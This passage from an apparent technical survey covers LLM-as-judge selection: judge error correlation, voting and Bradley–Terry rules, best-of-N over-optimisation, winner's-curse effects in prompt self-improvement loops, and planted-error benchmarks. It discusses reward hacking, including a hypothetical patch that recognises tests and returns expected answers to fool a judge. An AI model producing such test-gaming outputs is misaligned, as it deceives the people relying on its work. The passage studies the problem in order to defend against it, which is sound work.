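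In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On 1,000 pairs from the preference benchmark RewardBench, which is closer to choosing among candidates, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

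A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0 percent of the main task's items, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. The best judge beat the panel on the other three datasets, including RewardBench, where it scored 95.5 percent and the panel scored 92.7 percent. Giving more accurate judges more weight closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Using models from different companies did not guarantee different errors, since the three most correlated pairs on the main task all came from different families.

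This comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because a team needs labels to find the best judge and might pick a bad one without them. The nine judges averaged 67.5 percent on the main task, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would on average. A panel is thus a reasonable choice for a team that can't tell which judge is best, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges were wrong in 9.1 percent of the cases where all nine agreed.

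The correlation between judges varies from panel to panel, so each team should measure its own. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.21 for ten open-weight judges on RewardBench, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *JudgeMoE* found much higher averages, 0.78 among six small judges and 0.71 among three of them. By the formula above, both panels were equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, so the three extra judges added nothing.

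*JudgeMoE* learns from labelled data how much to trust each judge on each example. Across ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale, its mean rank correlation with human labels was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each combination. The gain over equal weights was clear, but the gain over the best judge could have been chance. After the researchers added six more combinations, the average gain over the best judge was 0.039 and statistically significant. However, some combinations shared examples. The correlations also weren't calculated separately for each request, so they don't directly measure how well the method chooses among candidate outputs for the same request.

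Adding a good judge can make a panel worse. On a set of translations, the specialised metric COMET had a correlation of 0.43 on its own, but adding it to a three-model *JudgeMoE* panel lowered the panel's correlation from 0.25 to 0.16. The researchers' selection procedure, which used separate validation data, correctly chose COMET alone.

*MoveBench* sets its judges' weights by hand at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Giving one judge a weight of 0.60 produced a slightly lower mean squared error (0.0177 compared with 0.0183), but the researchers kept the balanced weights so that no judge would dominate. This was a sensible choice because the validation set had only 30 questions.

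Repeated calls to one judge make an even weaker panel. Wang and colleagues ran 11 judge configurations three times each on 402 human-labelled criteria. Taking the majority verdict never changed a configuration's accuracy by more than half a point.

### Votes, ranks and ratings

When judges use the scale differently, averaging their scores gives the most weight to the judge whose marks vary most. A judge who gives marks from 2 to 10 will outvote one who gives only 7s and 8s. Combining ranks instead of scores avoids this. In a Borda count, each judge gives 0 points to the last of N candidates, 1 to the next-to-last, and so on up to N − 1 for the first. The candidate with the most points wins.

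Suppose three judges rank the candidates A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The points are:

A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins, even though three of the five judges prefer A to B. Without C, A would win by three points to two, so including C changes the result even though no judge ranked it first. This can be useful because it takes into account that two judges thought A worse than a weak alternative, but it can also mislead if the generator produces several near-copies of one answer. A majority vote between A and B does not depend on C, but with three or more candidates, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

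Ranks also discard the size of each difference between scores. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the rule based on wins and losses on each criterion did worse than raw scores in three of the four columns, and the gap was larger with the weaker judge.

When the judge compares candidates in pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can turn the results into one rating per candidate. It finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely, using the same formula that links rewards to preferences in a reward model. If every pair is compared equally often, the ranking is the same as one based on counting wins. The model is useful when some candidates have been compared more often or against stronger opponents. A candidate that has won every comparison has no finite best rating, so the software needs a mild assumption that ratings are not extreme.

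Elo ratings, which come from chess, follow a similar curve but change after each match. If candidate a has rating r_a and meets b, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400)),

and its new rating is r_a + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 0.64. Elo suits players whose strength changes over time. A fixed set of candidates does not change, yet their Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this.

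Any rule for combining scores needs a tie-breaking method that is fixed in advance. Taking the first candidate in the list is a poor choice if the order depends on something like which model wrote each candidate. It is better to compare the tied candidates on the most important criterion, then have the judge compare them directly in both orders, and choose at random if they are still tied.

### Checking whether the weights decide the winner

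Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, used eight weighted criteria to compare two models that answer technical support questions. They then tried equal weights and weights that favoured document retrieval. Composite scores typically changed by less than 3 percent, and the two models stayed in the same order on long questions.

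On long questions, no set of positive weights could have changed the order, because one model had the higher average on all eight criteria. On short questions, the other model did better on two criteria, including whether the documents supported its claims. Judging by the published averages, raising the weight of that criterion from 0.20 to 0.38 and shrinking the rest in proportion would have reversed the order. Testing only a few alternative weightings can easily miss such a reversal.

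A check on a set of candidates can therefore begin by asking whether one of them is at least as good as the others on every criterion. If so, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, the next step is to change the weights one at a time. For the three candidates above, with weights rescaled to add up to 1:

| Weights | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 | A |
| Equal | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 | A |
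| Accuracy raised by a fifth | 6.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 | C |
| Accuracy lowered by a fifth | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 | A |
| Style left out | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | C |

Raising the accuracy weight from 0.50 to 0.53 is enough to make C the winner. Few developers could defend a choice between those two numbers. The short Python program below varies all the weights at once, each by up to a fifth in either direction, and prints how often each candidate wins:

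```python
import numpy as np

scores = np.array([[4, 10, 10], [7, 7, 6], [9, 4, 5]])
weights = np.array([0.5, 0.3, 0.2])

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
trials = weights * rng.uniform(0.8, 1.2, size=(10000, 3))
winners = (trials @ scores.T).argmax(axis=1)
print(np.bincount(winners, minlength=3) / 10000)
```

A wins in about three quarters of the trials, and C wins most of the rest. A team can run the same program on every request in its audit set. If the winner rarely changes, equal weights are probably good enough. If it often changes, the team can use the reference labels to compare the recovery of a few sets of weights, keeping some requests aside to test the weights it chooses.

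## How many candidates to generate and how far to trust the winning score

A candidate can win because it is good or because the judge overrated it. Generating more candidates makes both more likely, so the winning score rises faster than the winner's quality. In some cases, the score keeps rising while the quality falls.

### Selection when the judge's errors are random

Suppose the candidates for one request have normally distributed qualities, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the judge adds an independent normal error with standard deviation τ. The scores then have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), and their correlation with quality is

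r = σ / √(σ² + τ²).

This is the within-prompt correlation. Let k_N be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of N scores is on average k_N standard deviations above the mean:

winner's expected score = m + k_N √(σ² + τ²)

Only part of that lead is real. Quality accounts for a share r² of the variance in the scores, so a candidate with score s has an expected quality of m + r²(s − m). Applying this to the winner gives

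winner's expected quality = m + r σ k_N.

With m = 0 and σ = τ = 1, r is 0.71 and the results are:

| Candidates | k_N | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Selection helps at every N, but the winner's score is always twice its true quality. A perfect judge would gain σk_N, so recovery equals r for any number of candidates. Landesberg's five judges roughly fit this, since each one's recovery was within 6 percentage points of its within-prompt correlation. Under the model, selecting from 40 responses should also gain 2.1 times as much as selecting from 4. The ratio was 2.2 in the earlier test with medical and scientific rubrics.

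Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average.

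The curse is weaker when the candidates really differ in quality. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction to their simulations. With errors of the same size and two equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 on average. If one candidate is better by 3, the average excess is only 0.06.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which in this model replaces each score s with m + r²(s − m). If the judge is equally noisy on every candidate, this lowers the winning score without changing the winner. The winner can change when some scores are more precise than others. Suppose the average m is 7, quality has a variance of 1, and a single judge call has an error variance of 1. Candidate A scored 9 on one call, and candidate B averaged 8.5 over ten. The adjusted scores are 8.0 for A and 8.4 for B, so B is the better choice.

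### What extra candidates are worth

The gain grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. In the table, going from 4 candidates to 16 adds 0.52 to the winner's quality, but going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.41. A better judge can help more than a larger set. Choosing among 4 candidates with a judge at r = 0.86 gives the same gain as choosing among 16 with a judge at r = 0.5.

Averaging repeated calls raises r, and so does using a panel, to the extent that its members' errors differ. But spreading the same number of judge calls over more candidates can work better. With the same equal spreads, scoring 16 candidates once each gives a winner worth 1.25, while scoring 4 candidates four times each gives 0.92. The larger set requires 12 more generations, so repeated calls may be the better choice when candidates are expensive to produce.

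Selection gains little when the candidates are nearly alike. If their spread in quality falls from 1 to 0.5 while the judge's error stays at 1, the correlation r between the judge's scores and true quality drops from 0.71 to 0.45, and the gain falls by more than two thirds. A higher sampling temperature may restore some variety, but it can also lower the average quality.

### When more candidates do harm

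More candidates always help in this model because the judge's errors are unrelated to the kind of output it is scoring. Real judges systematically misjudge some kinds of output. Suppose a judge scores 98 percent of candidates exactly right, and the quality of those candidates follows a standard normal distribution. The other 2 percent have a flaw that makes the judge score them +4 when their true quality is −2. An example could be a patch that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

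The chance that a set of N contains no flawed candidate is 0.98^N. If the set does contain one, it almost always wins, so

winner's expected quality ≈ 0.98^N × k_N − 2 × (1 − 0.98^N).

| Candidates | Chance of a flawed candidate | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 15% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 28% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 48% | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 64 | 73% | 3.5 | −0.8 |

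Quality peaks at eight candidates, while the winning score goes on rising. This is over-optimisation.

The judge with the blind spot correlates with quality almost as well here as the judge with random errors (0.70 compared with 0.71), so the correlation doesn't show how badly that judge does with many candidates. With 4 candidates, it does slightly better than the other judge (0.79 compared with 0.73), but with 64, its winners are worth −0.8 on average, compared with 1.7. An audit with 4 candidates per request therefore cannot justify using 64.

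Such an audit could still reveal the flaw soon after someone started reading the highest-scoring winners. Among 385 requests with four candidates each, about 31 candidates would have the flaw, and nearly all of them would win with unusually high scores. If a gate then caught nine in ten flawed candidates, the average quality at N = 64 would rise from −0.8 to about 1.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. A "gold" reward model stood in for human labellers, and other reward models learned from its labels. When the learned models chose among outputs, the gain in gold score followed

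gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection shifts the outputs from what the generator normally produces. For best-of-N without ties, this divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 0.64 at N = 4 and 3.2 at N = 64. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the learned reward model, which made the gold score predictable. Larger generators gained less from selection but suffered about as much over-optimisation.

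Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their model, no selection rule can gain more than

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data set the limit and harder selection cannot raise it. More data raise it slowly. With p = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling by about 10 percent.

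The predicted pattern explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people. The formula is also of little use for prompted judges, because they did not learn the task from a known number of comparisons.

### Finding the peak and selecting less hard

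Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true quality has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If that is right, a team that has passed a peak doesn't need to look for a higher one.

The theorem seems too broad, since it is stated for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality. In the example with the blind spot, quality peaks at N = 8 and falls close to −2 by N = 300, but it eventually rises again because a set of 100,000 candidates usually includes an ordinary one that deserves a score above 4, and that candidate wins. Capping quality at 6 and adding a constant would satisfy the theorem's conditions without removing the second turning point. A single peak follows if expected quality rises with the score up to some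 level and then falls, which is a reasonable working assumption for the values of N that most systems can handle.

Khalaf and colleagues' simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Their procedure, HedgeTune, estimates its position from outputs that have both judge scores and reference labels. Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which chooses candidate i with probability

e^(λs_i) / (e^(λs_1) + … + e^(λs_N)).

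At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The four patches in the opening example scored 8.0, 7.8, 8.4 and 5.6. With λ = 1, the system chooses patch C, the one that writes false dates, 44 percent of the time, A 29 percent, B 24 percent and D 3 percent. With λ = 5, it chooses C 84 percent of the time. A lower λ limits the damage from a judge's worst errors, but it passes over the best candidate more often when the judge is right.

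A third method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random for each request. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between scoring high and staying close to the generator's normal output. A team still needs reference labels to set the average number of candidates, as it does for N or λ.

### The dispute over best-of-N

Researchers disagree about whether best-of-N is a sound rule even with a well-chosen N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far its average quality falls short of a good target. Leaving out constants and putting quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is

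C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

Here ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and C is larger when the generator seldom produces outputs as good as the target's. The first term shrinks as N grows because the generator has more chances to produce a good output. The second grows because best-of-N can return a particular output up to N times as often as the generator produces it in a single sample. If the judge's errors are concentrated on outputs favored this way, the mean squared error among winners can be N times ε².

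With the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is of order ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. For ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, these are 0.046 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. It calculates a cutoff from the scores and chooses only among candidates above it, each with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A separate setting controls how cautious the selection is, so generating more candidates does not make it more aggressive.

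These guarantees cover the worst case, and best-of-N seems to do better in practice. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated method in the experiments of the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote. They replace average quality with the win rate, which is how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one, and measure the judge's error by how often it orders pairs wrongly. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

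The choice of measure matters because a win rate ignores the size of a loss. In the example with the blind spot, the winner of four candidates beats an ordinary candidate about 74 percent of the time. If flawed candidates were worth −200 instead of −2, the win rate would still be 74 percent, but average quality would fall from 0.8 to about −15. Win rate is a sensible measure for chat answers, where a bad one wastes a minute of the reader's time. The newer result offers little reassurance about patches that a system merges automatically, where a bad one can do much more harm.

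Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N does harm even on their measure. Their remedy is to generate many candidates and choose at random from the top-scoring fraction. Applied to the two imaginary judges above, it gives these average qualities:

| Rule | Judge with random errors | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Best of 64 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Random choice from the top 8 of 64 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

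The random choice loses 0.5 if the judge has no blind spot but avoids a loss of 1.9 if it does. It needs 64 candidates to do slightly better than the best of 8, so it makes most sense when candidates take little compute to generate and nobody knows where the peak is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead penalise outputs that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those, and the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the response's score. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the answers, and an older reward model, OASST, scored them. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent:

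| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses at N = 512. However, the penalty alone, which chooses the most typical response, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks and beat the combination on two. The reward model was evidently a poor judge of these answers, so the experiment does not show that a good judge needs the penalty. Typical answers are often right on school mathematics, but the same penalty could reject an unusual but correct proof.

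Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study the best number of samples, N, in a simplified model that can be analysed exactly. The generator predicts a number, and the judge gives higher scores to predictions closer to its own estimate of the answer. Every extra sample reduces the error if that estimate is near the truth, but if it is far off, the error starts to grow beyond some number of samples. Favouring high scores more strongly narrows the range of judges for which more samples are safe. The ideal judge's estimate lies slightly beyond the truth, which compensates for the generator's predictions being too close to zero in this model.

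In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan warn that, more generally, hard selection can backfire when worse answers tend to have extreme scores. A team can check for this in its audit data by comparing the labels of candidates with unusually high scores to the labels of candidates just below them.

They also found a best number of samples and a best degree of softness when testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with Mistral-7B as judge. With a nearly ideal judge, error shrank in proportion to N^−0.187 for Llama and N^−0.063 for a small DeepSeek model. At those rates, going from 4 candidates to 64 would cut the error by only 40 percent for Llama and 16 percent for the DeepSeek model.

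### Loops that keep whatever scores better

The winner's curse can build up when a system makes many choices with the same small test, as systems that improve their own prompts often do. A model proposes revised prompts, the system scores each on a fixed set of test items, and the best one replaces the current prompt if it scores higher.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops with Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions, producing four rewrites per round. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They measured accuracy separately on another 600 items that the loops never used. The scores came from answer keys, so their errors were due to the small number of items used for scoring in the loops, not to a judge's opinions.

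When the loops reused 16 test items, their final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256 items. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Most rewrites after the first round made the prompt worse, so there were many chances for a worse prompt to score higher by luck.

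The reported gains were especially misleading when the starting prompt was already good. Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen3.5-4B in their own loop and in the prompt optimiser GEPA. The gains in percentage points were:

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Held-out, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Held-out, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
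| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Each figure averages only four or five runs, so the small held-out differences may be due to chance. The large overstatements with 16 items recur throughout the study.

None of the stricter rules tested for accepting changes beat the greedy rule, which keeps any change that improves the score. On TREC, requiring statistical significance reduced the held-out gain by 7.4 points with one model size and 12.3 with the other. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below greedy on average, and a Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below, though chance could explain either difference. Strict rules block harmful changes but also reject useful ones. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the test items may already make the greedy rule stricter, because later rewrites have to beat a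 score that the current prompt earned partly by luck, but they did not establish that this is the cause.

Using a larger test set did not always lead to better prompts either. It raised held-out gains on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger, but did not raise them on GSM8K. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA gained about as much using 16 items as using 256, because the smaller set let it try about ten times as many prompts. A small set can therefore be enough to find an improvement but useless for measuring it.

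These experiments used models of up to 27 billion parameters and covered only prompts for tasks with definite answers. Scores for code-writing agents also vary from run to run, which would probably make the curse worse.

### Rescoring the winner

The practical rule is to rescore the winner on data not used to choose it. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop that produced the final prompt. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred fresh items.

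For a single answer or patch, fresh data means a new judgment. In the model with random errors, the winner of 16 candidates has an average winning score of 2.50, but a second independent score averages 1.25, which matches its average true quality. If the judge has a blind spot, calling it again does not help, because a flawed patch will score 4 again. The second check should be one whose errors differ from the first's, such as tests that the selection step did not run, a different kind of judge, or a person.

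A fresh score from a second check is less trustworthy if the system works down the ranking until a candidate passes. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5 percent of bad candidates and its errors are independent. If all 16 candidates are bad, the system will accept one 56 percent of the time. Designers should set in advance how many candidates can take the second check.

When fresh items are scarce, a team can repeatedly split them into one part for choosing and another for reporting, then average the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for a fixed shortlist of prompts and provides confidence intervals. Its main experiments weight the prompts by score in each split instead of taking the top one, and a prompt scoring 0.80 gets only 1.1 times the weight of one scoring 0.70. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average,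 so a team that will deploy only the top prompt should estimate its performance with a rule that favors the highest score more strongly.

To choose N, the number of candidates per request, a team can generate 64 candidates for each audit request, find the highest-scoring one among the first 4, 8, 16, 32 and all 64, and have people label only those winners. Each doubling changes the winner about half the time, so this takes about three labels per request instead of 64. Plotting the winners' average quality against N shows where the gains level off or reverse. These averages are noisy, and the highest may be partly due to chance, so the team should choose the smallest N that does nearly as well and measure its quality again on new requests.

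## How well judges choose among answers and reports

Exam questions provide the clearest test of a judge, because an answer key shows which candidate answers are correct. Research reports and clinical advice have no answer key, so researchers plant known errors in them or pay experts to rate them.

### Exam questions

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges rank answers to 15,336 questions from four reasoning benchmarks. In the main experiment, an inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Preview), answered each question at least 16 times and gave its reasoning. In separate calls, the same model ranked these candidate answers in sets of eight. It saw the candidates' reasoning, in shuffled order, but not their chosen options or the answer key.

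The measure was rank AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same set, where 0.5 is chance. It measures whether the ranking contains useful information, which is different from top-1 accuracy. For example, suppose a set has two correct candidates and six wrong ones, which makes 12 pairs. A judge that ranks the correct candidates second and third orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly and scores 0.83, even though its first choice is wrong. Ranking them first and last gives a correct first choice but a score of only 0.5.

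On the questions where correct answers were rarest, rank AUC was below 0.5, so the judge ranked correct candidates below wrong ones more often than not. Rank AUC rose steeply as correct answers became more common. The fitted curve was halfway through its rise above chance when 14.7 percent of a question's candidates were correct. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, which Ji and colleagues analysed separately, the halfway point was 28.6 percent.

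The pattern remained when every set contained exactly two correct candidates and six wrong ones, so the number of correct answers in a set does not explain it. Questions that the generator usually gets wrong also tend to produce wrong answers that are hard to tell from right ones. The judge is therefore weakest where selection is most needed. A random draw is usually right when nine in ten candidates are correct, but when only one in twenty is, a good result depends on finding it, and the judge is likely to accept the same wrong reasoning the generator did.

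Another experiment suggests that the judge relies heavily on its own estimate of the correct answer. In 713 sets where correct candidates were outnumbered, rank AUC was 0.684 when the judge was given both answers and reasoning, and 0.654 when it was given only the answers. The reasoning still affected its rankings, because pairing answers with other candidates' reasoning lowered rank AUC to 0.482.

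A judge that is better than the generator at the task may not have this weakness. Ji and colleagues also used DeepSeek to rank candidates from another model, Mimo v2.5. The judge again did much worse when correct answers were rare if Mimo's reasoning was turned on, but with reasoning off it did about equally well however rare they were. This is probably because a model that doesn't reason also fails on questions that a reasoning judge can answer easily.

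### Combining votes with the judge's ranking

When candidates give short answers that can match exactly, a system can also choose the most common one. Ji and colleagues compared this majority vote with the judge's first choice, and with rules that combine the two, on 81,390 fixed sets of eight candidates. The sets came from 16,278 questions in five benchmarks. The combined rules give the candidate in position i of the judge's ranking, counting from 0, the weight

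w = (8 − i)^t

and add up the weights behind each answer. At t = 0, every candidate counts equally, which is a majority vote. At t = 5, the first candidate outweighs the other seven together, so the judge alone decides.

With t = 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose the judge ranks a wrong answer first that no other candidate gave. The correct answer is in places 2, 3 and 6, and a more popular wrong answer fills the other four. The totals are:

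wrong answer ranked first: 64

correct answer: 49 + 36 + 9 = 94

popular wrong answer: 25 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 46

The vote and the judge would each have chosen a wrong answer, but the combined rule chooses the correct one. Across all the sets, the results were:

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Vote and ranking combined (t = 2 to 4) | 70.82–70.95% |

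The combined rule gained about 7 points over the vote without generating any new candidates, though it needed the judge's ranking. Ji and colleagues found the best values of t on the same questions they used to report accuracy, but t values of 2, 3 and 4 gave nearly identical results, so this can't have inflated the figure much.

A bigger concern is that each prompt used to generate a candidate asked the model to consider one particular option, which changed from one attempt to the next. The model could choose another, but its answers were probably more scattered than in ordinary sampling, which would weaken the vote. Nearly three quarters of the questions also came from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro.

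The judge's first choice beat the vote by 6.0 points when fewer than an eighth of a question's candidates were correct, even though the judge's rankings were least reliable there. The vote rarely selects an answer that so few candidates give, so even a poor judge can improve on it. When more than five eighths of the candidates, but not all, were correct, the judge's first choice did 3.2 points worse than the vote. A team that can count matching answers should therefore not let the judge overrule a large majority without good evidence from the team's own audit.

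The judge's advantage over the vote also shrank as the number of candidates grew. It was 13.5 points with two candidates, where a vote can do no better than a random draw. With 14 or 16 candidates, there was no clear difference between the judge's first choice and the vote.

In one comparison, letting the generator reason helped more than adding a judge. With 16 candidates from Mimo without reasoning, a plain vote was right on 20.3 percent of questions, and the first choice of the judge, DeepSeek, was right on 57.7 percent. When Mimo reasoned, a plain vote on the same questions was right on 61.8 percent, and the judge raised this to 64.8 percent. The rotating prompts may have scattered the non-reasoning model's answers especially badly, so the 37-point gain from judging them is not typical.

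Letting the models discuss their answers was a poor substitute for a judge's ranking. On 2,450 medical questions, five copies of DeepSeek answered separately, read one another's responses and answered again, and a judge then produced the final answer. Accuracy was 42.2 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for a vote without discussion, and the discussion used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common initial answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the group gave that wrong answer 73 percent of the time.

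These experiments are recent (mid-2026) but used only two models, both inexpensive. They measured whether the final answer was correct, so a winning candidate may contain faulty reasoning even when its answer is correct, which matters if someone will rely on the explanation.

### Research reports with a planted error

Two research reports almost never match, so a system can't choose between them by vote. The same is true of open-ended chat answers. On those, the judge in Landesberg's main benchmark achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

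*Time to REFLECT* tests whether a judge prefers a research agent's work to a copy with one planted error. A language model introduced each error by rewriting only one step or passage, and two annotators checked every pair. The benchmark has 140 pairs with errors in the agent's reasoning, 132 with errors in its use of tools such as web search, and 200 with errors in the final report. Any other faults in the original appear in both versions.

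The planted errors vary greatly in importance. One swaps two citation numbers, so each claim cites the wrong source. Another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, in a claim about fertiliser. A third only changes "admits" to "admit", and a judge could reasonably give both versions of that report the same score.

The main test had 14 judges score each version separately, mostly from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and averaged the marks. Six of them did as follows (in percent):

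| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

The highest score in each column is also the highest of all 14 judges. These results look worse than flipping a coin, but 50 percent is the wrong baseline. The scoring rule counts a judge as right only if it gives the sound version a strictly higher score, so every tie is a failure. A judge that ties on a share t of pairs and guesses on the rest would score

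(1 − t) / 2,

or 30 percent if it ties on 40 percent of pairs. Qwen3-32B failed on all 140 reasoning pairs, whereas guessing without ties would have got about 70 right. It almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

The published accuracies don't separate ties from wrong choices, so they give only a range for how often these judges would choose correctly. For reports, GPT-5.3-Codex scored the sound version higher in 47.5 percent of pairs. Its rate of correct choices could therefore range from 47.5 percent (if it scored the flawed version higher in all the other pairs) to 73.8 percent (if all the others were ties, broken at random).

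When the same scores decide whether a report is good enough to use, a tie between the original and flawed versions is a failure, because the planted error did not lower the report's score. The best judge lowered its score for fewer than half of the flawed reports, and some of those lower scores may have come from random variation rather than from noticing the error.

The strict rule also helps explain why accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the sound version from a larger set. That version must beat every flawed one, and a tie with any of them counts as a failure.

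Judging a single step or passage at a time worked much better than judging the whole document. For reports, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 38.0 to 55.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5 to 56.9 percent. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a real system doesn't know which passage contains an error and would have to score them all. Random variation in the other scores could then hide the faulty passage's score. Whole-document judging was better at finding some faults that depend on context, such as drifting away from the question.

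Scoring reports on separate criteria was also more accurate than asking for one overall mark. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged single passages, its accuracy was 56.9 percent with separate criteria and 23.2 percent without them. Some of that difference may come from separate criteria producing fewer ties. For records of the agent's work, separate criteria sometimes reduced accuracy, especially with weaker judges.

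The test is harder than ordinary selection in one respect, because its two texts are nearly identical, while real candidate reports differ in many ways and may be easier to tell apart. But a judge could still choose a report with a fabricated finding if it is better written than its rivals. The strongest judges in the study date from early 2026, and newer models may detect more flaws.

### Advice for health workers in Rwanda

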